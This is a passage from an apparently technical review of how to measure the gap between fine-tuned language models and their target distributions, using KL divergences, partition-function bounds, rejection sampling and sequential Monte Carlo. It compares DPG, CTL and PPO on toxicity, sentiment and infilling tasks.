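| Method | Toxicity, exact | Toxicity, approximate | Sentiment, exact | Sentiment, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPG | 1.51 / 1.50 | 2.35 / 2.48 | 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
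| CTL | 2.54 / 2.68 | 2.99 / 3.22 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.60 |
| SIXO | 2.37 / 2.52 | 2.70 / 3.05 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.68 |
| Soft-RL twists | 3.23 / 3.24 | 3.48 / 3.49 | 1.28 / 0.94 | 2.09 / 1.76 |

Most of these divergences are higher than in the main comparison because the runs were shorter, as exact samples are slow to collect. On toxicity, exact samples improved DPG by 0.8 to 1.0 nats and CTL by about half as much. On sentiment, they did not improve CTL but improved DPG enough to match it.

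The authors conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available for training, and CTL when they are not. Their evidence for DPG is strong, but their evidence for CTL comes mostly from the sentiment task. On toxicity, the two methods tie after full training, and in the shorter runs DPG is ahead by more than 0.6 nats even with approximate samples.

Makhzani's three coauthors continued with CTL in later work without him. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a sampler to find a model's low-reward outputs, so that further training can make those outputs less likely. They chose to minimize KL(σ||q) so that the sampler would cover as many kinds of bad output as possible. Among the losses of this type that they tried, a modified CTL did best in preliminary experiments.

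### Equal budgets

PPO's place in the rankings also depends on whether training effort is measured in samples or gradient steps. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, four in these experiments, while the other methods take one. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, because sampling takes the most computation, so PPO took four times as many gradient steps as the others. With equal numbers of steps, it would have trained on only a quarter as many samples. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the number of steps per batch, and a different choice might have improved PPO's results.

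On infilling, CTL needs at least two samples from its own distribution for every continuation, so a batch of 100 covered only 25 continuations, compared with 100 for the other methods. The authors kept the batch size equal to control for memory use and acknowledge that this arguably put CTL at a disadvantage.

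## When the method works and what it leaves out

All of these comparisons depended on exact target samples, which are often hard to get. The upper bound requires one exact sample for every planted run, and KL(σ||q) is an average over many of them. Zhao and colleagues obtained their samples by simulation for infilling and by rejection sampling for toxicity and sentiment.

### Exact samples by simulation and by rejection

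The simulation trick applies when the potential is the probability of some observation given the output, such as a continuation that has to follow it. Finding outputs that fit a given observation is hard, so the trick instead draws an output from the base model first, then draws an observation given that output. The pair has the same joint probability in either order, so the output is an exact sample from the target that this observation defines. For infilling, Zhao and colleagues generated 25 tokens with TinyStories. They used the last ten as the given continuation, which made the first fifteen an exact sample of text leading into it.

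This takes almost no compute, but the user can't choose the observation. The infilling results therefore cover only continuations that the base model tends to write. A user who wants text that leads into their own sentence can't get an exact sample this way, so they can't compute an upper bound.

Rejection sampling works for a target the developer chooses, provided that the potential φ never exceeds a known value M. It draws outputs from the base model and keeps each output s with probability φ(s)/M. The kept outputs follow the target exactly, and the expected share kept is Z/M. When the potential is a classifier's probability, M = 1. In the paper's experiments, collecting 2,000 exact samples took several hours for toxicity and less than an hour for sentiment.

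With M = 1, the share of outputs that survive rejection is already an estimate of Z. With 2,000 survivors and a count of the rejected outputs, log Z can be estimated to within about 0.04 nats at 95% confidence. The bounds, then, were not needed for toxicity and sentiment. They are more useful when exact samples are scarce, since a single survivor leaves log Z uncertain by more than a nat. They are also useful with the simulation trick, which has no rejection rate.

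The upper bound is also of limited use for rare behaviours, because it requires planting an exact sample, and none is available if nobody has ever seen the model produce the behaviour. A bad output that red-teamers found by searching isn't an exact sample, because they didn't draw it with the target's probabilities. The remaining option is to count occurrences in the base model's outputs. If a million outputs contain no instance, we can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs at most about three times in a million.

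The number of exact samples also affects the sampling error in the divergence KL(σ||q), which would be ten times as large with 20 samples as with 2,000. For toxicity, the error would then be 0.5 to 1.0 nats, nearly as much as the best models' divergences. The authors expect practitioners to usually have far fewer than 2,000 exact samples.

### Sharpened targets and RLHF

Raising the classifier's probability to a power β above 1 sharpens the target, so that it more strongly favours text to which the classifier assigns a high probability. Zhao and colleagues tried this with φ(s) = p(toxic)^10. They write that they can no longer generate exact samples for such a target and therefore cannot bound log Z from above.

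That is too pessimistic, because the tenth power of a probability is still at most 1, so rejection sampling works with M = 1 as before. This is equivalent to drawing the classifier's label ten times and keeping the story only if all ten draws are "toxic". Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) did this with the same base model and classifier in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. They kept 0.06% of stories, or about one in 1,700, compared with 0.99% for the unsharpened target. An upper bound was therefore available, though each exact sample required generating roughly sixteen times as many stories.

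Ordinary RLHF targets, where φ(s) = exp(β·r(s)), are harder because a reward model's score often has no known maximum, which leaves M undefined. A developer can cap the reward, but the exact samples then come from the target with the capped reward.

Even with a known maximum, the cost can be prohibitive. Setting q = σ in the identity for the RLHF objective gives log Z = β·E_σ[r] − KL(σ||p0). Since the average reward can't exceed the maximum,

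share kept = Z/M ≤ exp(−KL(σ||p0))

If the target is 20 nats from the base model, rejection sampling keeps at most one output in 485 million. Zhao and colleagues use targets of this kind in their 2025 paper on undesirable outputs, and they call exact sampling "generally intractable".

Without exact samples, only the lower bound on log Z is available. Adding it to the average over the model's own outputs gives a lower bound on KL(q||σ), which can show that a model is far from its target but not that it is close.

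Exact samples are easy to get in a few settings. Golowich and colleagues constructed one for language models, which they call prompt switching. The base distribution is a model's output under one prompt, the target is the same model's output under another, and the potential is the ratio of the two probabilities. Running the model with the second prompt gives exact samples from the target, and Z is exactly 1, so this would make a good test of the bounds.

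In physics, Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Foresight* how likely a molecule or a field is to move from an ordinary state to a rare one within a given time. Their dynamics are reversible, meaning that in equilibrium every path is as likely backwards as forwards. They start simulations in the rare state, keep those that end in the ordinary one, and read them backwards as exact samples of the rare transition. As with the simulation trick, these samples cover the average over ordinary starting states. For a particular starting state, the researchers rely on what their networks have learned. Language models generate text in one direction and have no such symmetry, so nobody can start from a toxic ending and run the model backwards.

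### How many samples tight bounds take

An exact sample makes the upper bound valid, but not necessarily tight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that approximately exp(KL(σ||q)) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation with simple importance sampling.

For the one-in-a-million event with the base model as the proposal, the rule gives about a million samples, which agrees with the limit on the upper bound. For the trained models in the toxicity comparison, with divergences of 1 to 2 nats, it gives three to eight samples, so the 500 that Makhzani and coauthors used there were ample.

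For infilling, DPG's divergence of 4.90 nats corresponds to about 130 samples, CTL's 8.87 to about 7,000 and PPO's 14.07 to about 1.3 million. K = 500 exceeds only DPG's threshold. This helps explain why the authors estimated log Z for infilling from DPG alone, though they also wanted to save computation. But the 4.90 nats is an average over continuations, so some continuations need many more than 130 samples.

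The rule is only a rough guide. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) quotes the theorem in full. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) applies it to rare events, and in the notation used here, a sample size of K = exp(KL(σ||q) + t) guarantees

E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2·√P_σ( log(σ(s)/q(s)) > KL(σ||q) + t/2 )

where P_σ is a probability under the target. Getting the first term down to 10% takes t = 9.2, which means 10,000 times as many samples as the rule suggests. The second term is small only if few target outputs have a log ratio far above the average. In practice, fewer samples may do.

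For the sharpened toxicity target, Kim and colleagues alternately retrained the base model on SMC's outputs and relearned the twists. They report that KL(σ||q) for the twist-induced proposal q fell from 7.97 to 7.03 and then 7.02 nats. By the rule, the required number of samples fell from about 2,900 to 1,100.

These figures look odd given the reported rejection rate. The base model's divergence from the target is E_σ[log φ] − log Z. With Z = 0.0006, −log Z is 7.4 nats. The exact samples had an average toxicity of 0.913, so the first term is at most 10·log 0.913 = −0.9. The base model's divergence is therefore at most about 6.5 nats, which is lower than that of any of the three trained proposals. If both experiments used stories of the same length, either the trained proposals cover the target less well than the base model does, or the value of log Z used to compute the reported divergences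 is too low.

### Can the conditions for SMC be checked?

Resampling can reduce the number of samples needed, but only if the twists are good enough. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* measures their quality by the Bellman error, the gap between a twist and the average twist one token later. If the relative error is at most about 1/T for outputs of T tokens, the computation SMC needs grows only polynomially with T. With larger errors, any sampler can need exponentially many steps in the worst case.

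The guarantee is loose. For 20 tokens, a Bellman error of 5% and a twist that at most doubles or halves with each token, the paper's formula requires about 1.7 million partial outputs to keep every event's probability within 0.1 of its true value.

The condition also applies to every possible partial output, so nobody can verify it in full, but it is easy to check on the partial outputs that a run visits. With the twist-induced proposal, the incremental weight at each step before the last token equals the average next twist divided by the current one, so a weight far from 1 indicates a violation. Weights near 1 don't rule out violations at partial outputs the run didn't visit.

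Golowich and colleagues use two conditions of their own, one on the proposal and one on the twists. They describe the first as "essentially impossible to compute" for their language model, and their estimates of the second were too noisy to use. They replaced both with KL divergences, which they could estimate because prompt switching gave them target samples. Both divergences tracked SMC's sampling error well with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 32 partial outputs.

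They also object that methods based on the partition function guarantee tight bounds only if SMC is accurate. This is true, but when SMC is inaccurate the bounds are usually far apart, so the user can see the problem. The main exception is bad luck with the exact samples. If 10% of the target's probability lies in a mode that the proposal never reaches, twenty exact samples will all miss that mode 12% of the time, and the bounds may then agree on the wrong value.

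### Access to the models, prompt by prompt

The divergence formulas use the probability of each output under both the base model and the tuned one, so someone who can only send prompts and read the replies can't compute them. Many systems are also set never to sample the least likely tokens, and if the target gives any probability to an output with such a token, KL(σ||q) is infinite.

The method is also harder to apply to models that reason before they answer, because the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and this sum is as hard to compute as Z. An evaluator can treat the reasoning and the answer as one output, but the divergence then also counts differences in reasoning that users may not care about.

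Since every prompt has its own Z, a result for one prompt can't be applied to another. Averaging over many prompts, as in the infilling experiment, takes a lot of computation. Estimating log Z alone took 500,000 samples there. The average can also hide failures. If a model is 10 nats further from its target on 1% of prompts, the average rises by only 0.1 nats.

### Close to the target, but is it the right target?

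Zhao and colleagues give an example of the kind of story their method produces for the sharpened toxicity target. A girl called Lily gets her thumb stuck in her shoe at the park. Her friends can't free it, she goes to the hospital for a bandage, and she never returns to the park. The classifier rated this story as about 88% likely to be toxic. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is probably because of words such as "suck", "hurt" and "cry".

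The paper presents Lily's story as evidence that its method can control outputs, which is correct under its definition of the target. The classifier rates the story 88% toxic, so its potential is 0.88^10 ≈ 0.28, more than a quarter of the maximum, whereas a story rated 50% toxic gets 0.001. A perfect sampler would also produce stories like Lily's. The error is in the classifier, and neither divergence measures it. A sampler used for red-teaming could therefore score almost perfectly on both divergences and still return mostly harmless text.

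Even with a sound potential, someone who needs only one correct answer may not need to match the whole target. Golowich and colleagues ran SMC on ten problems from the mathematics benchmark Math500, where the target is the base model's distribution over correct solutions. They varied the sharpness of the scores for partial solutions and compared accuracy with a divergence that penalizes missing modes. A larger divergence often went with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also lose some kinds of correct ones.

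Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. They used SMC to make small models satisfy constraints in four tasks: Python code for data science, database queries, goal inference and molecule design. The small models outperformed models more than eight times larger, and the researchers attribute the gains to a better approximation of the target distribution.

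How they measured closeness helps to reconcile the two findings. For a single sample, Loula and colleagues estimate

log Z − KL(q||σ) = E_q[ log( p0(s)·φ(s) / q(s) ) ]

The right side doesn't contain log Z, and Z is the same for every method, so a higher value means a smaller KL(q||σ). This divergence can be small even when q misses modes of σ, while the one used in the mathematics experiment grows when modes are missing. A sampler that produces only a few kinds of correct answer can therefore do well on the first divergence and badly on the second, and still solve the task.

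For importance sampling with K samples, the estimate uses the distribution over whole runs, as the lower bound on log Z does. Divergences between runs are at least as large as those between returned outputs, so the estimate may understate how good the outputs are. It can rank methods without exact samples, but because it is one-sided, it doesn't show whether the best of them is 0.1 or 10 nats from the target.

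### Longer outputs and later use

The experiments in the 2024 paper were small even by the standards of the time. Most of the measured outputs were 10 to 20 tokens long, and every experiment ran on a single GPU, taking at most nine hours per method. The 200-token story about Lily is only an example, and the paper reports no divergence for it.

Length matters because the divergence of a whole output is the sum of the average divergences at each token. CTL's KL(σ||q) of 1.07 nats on toxicity is about 0.05 nats per token. At the same rate, a 200-token story would have a divergence of 10.7 nats and need about 44,000 samples, and a 1,000-token answer would need more than 10^23. The rate may not stay constant, but importance sampling over complete outputs clearly can't keep working as outputs get much longer.

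Resampling could make up much of the difference. Fan and colleagues show that, without resampling, the relative variance of the estimate of Z, multiplied by the number of samples, is at least exp(KL(σ||q)) − 1. If resampling splits the run into L blocks with equal shares of the divergence, this minimum falls to L·(exp(KL(σ||q)/L) − 1). For a divergence of 10.7 nats and ten blocks, the minimum is 19 instead of 44,000. Errors in the twists add to the variance, so the actual gain is smaller. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the learned proposal was enough for a simple field, but a small molecule simulated over 16,000 steps needed resampling. The new SMC upper bound made no difference for 20-token stories, but it may therefore matter more for long outputs.

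Makhzani's coauthors have since pursued only the sampling half of the method. In their 2025 paper on undesirable outputs, Zhao and colleagues "focus just on the sampling component" of probabilistic inference and leave aside the normalizing constant.

In a toy experiment, the researchers calculated exactly how often the trained model produced bad outputs. DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued the prompt "This man is a" by at most two tokens, and an output was bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. The calculation adds the probability of a bad first token to that of a bad second token after each acceptable first one, which takes about 50,000 evaluations of the model. Standard reinforcement learning quickly made bad outputs rarer but then stalled, while RePULSe, the paper's own training method, reduced them to a much lower level with nearly the same average reward.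 The calculation requires no exact target samples, but the outputs have to be very short because a third token would raise the number of evaluations to about 2.5 billion.
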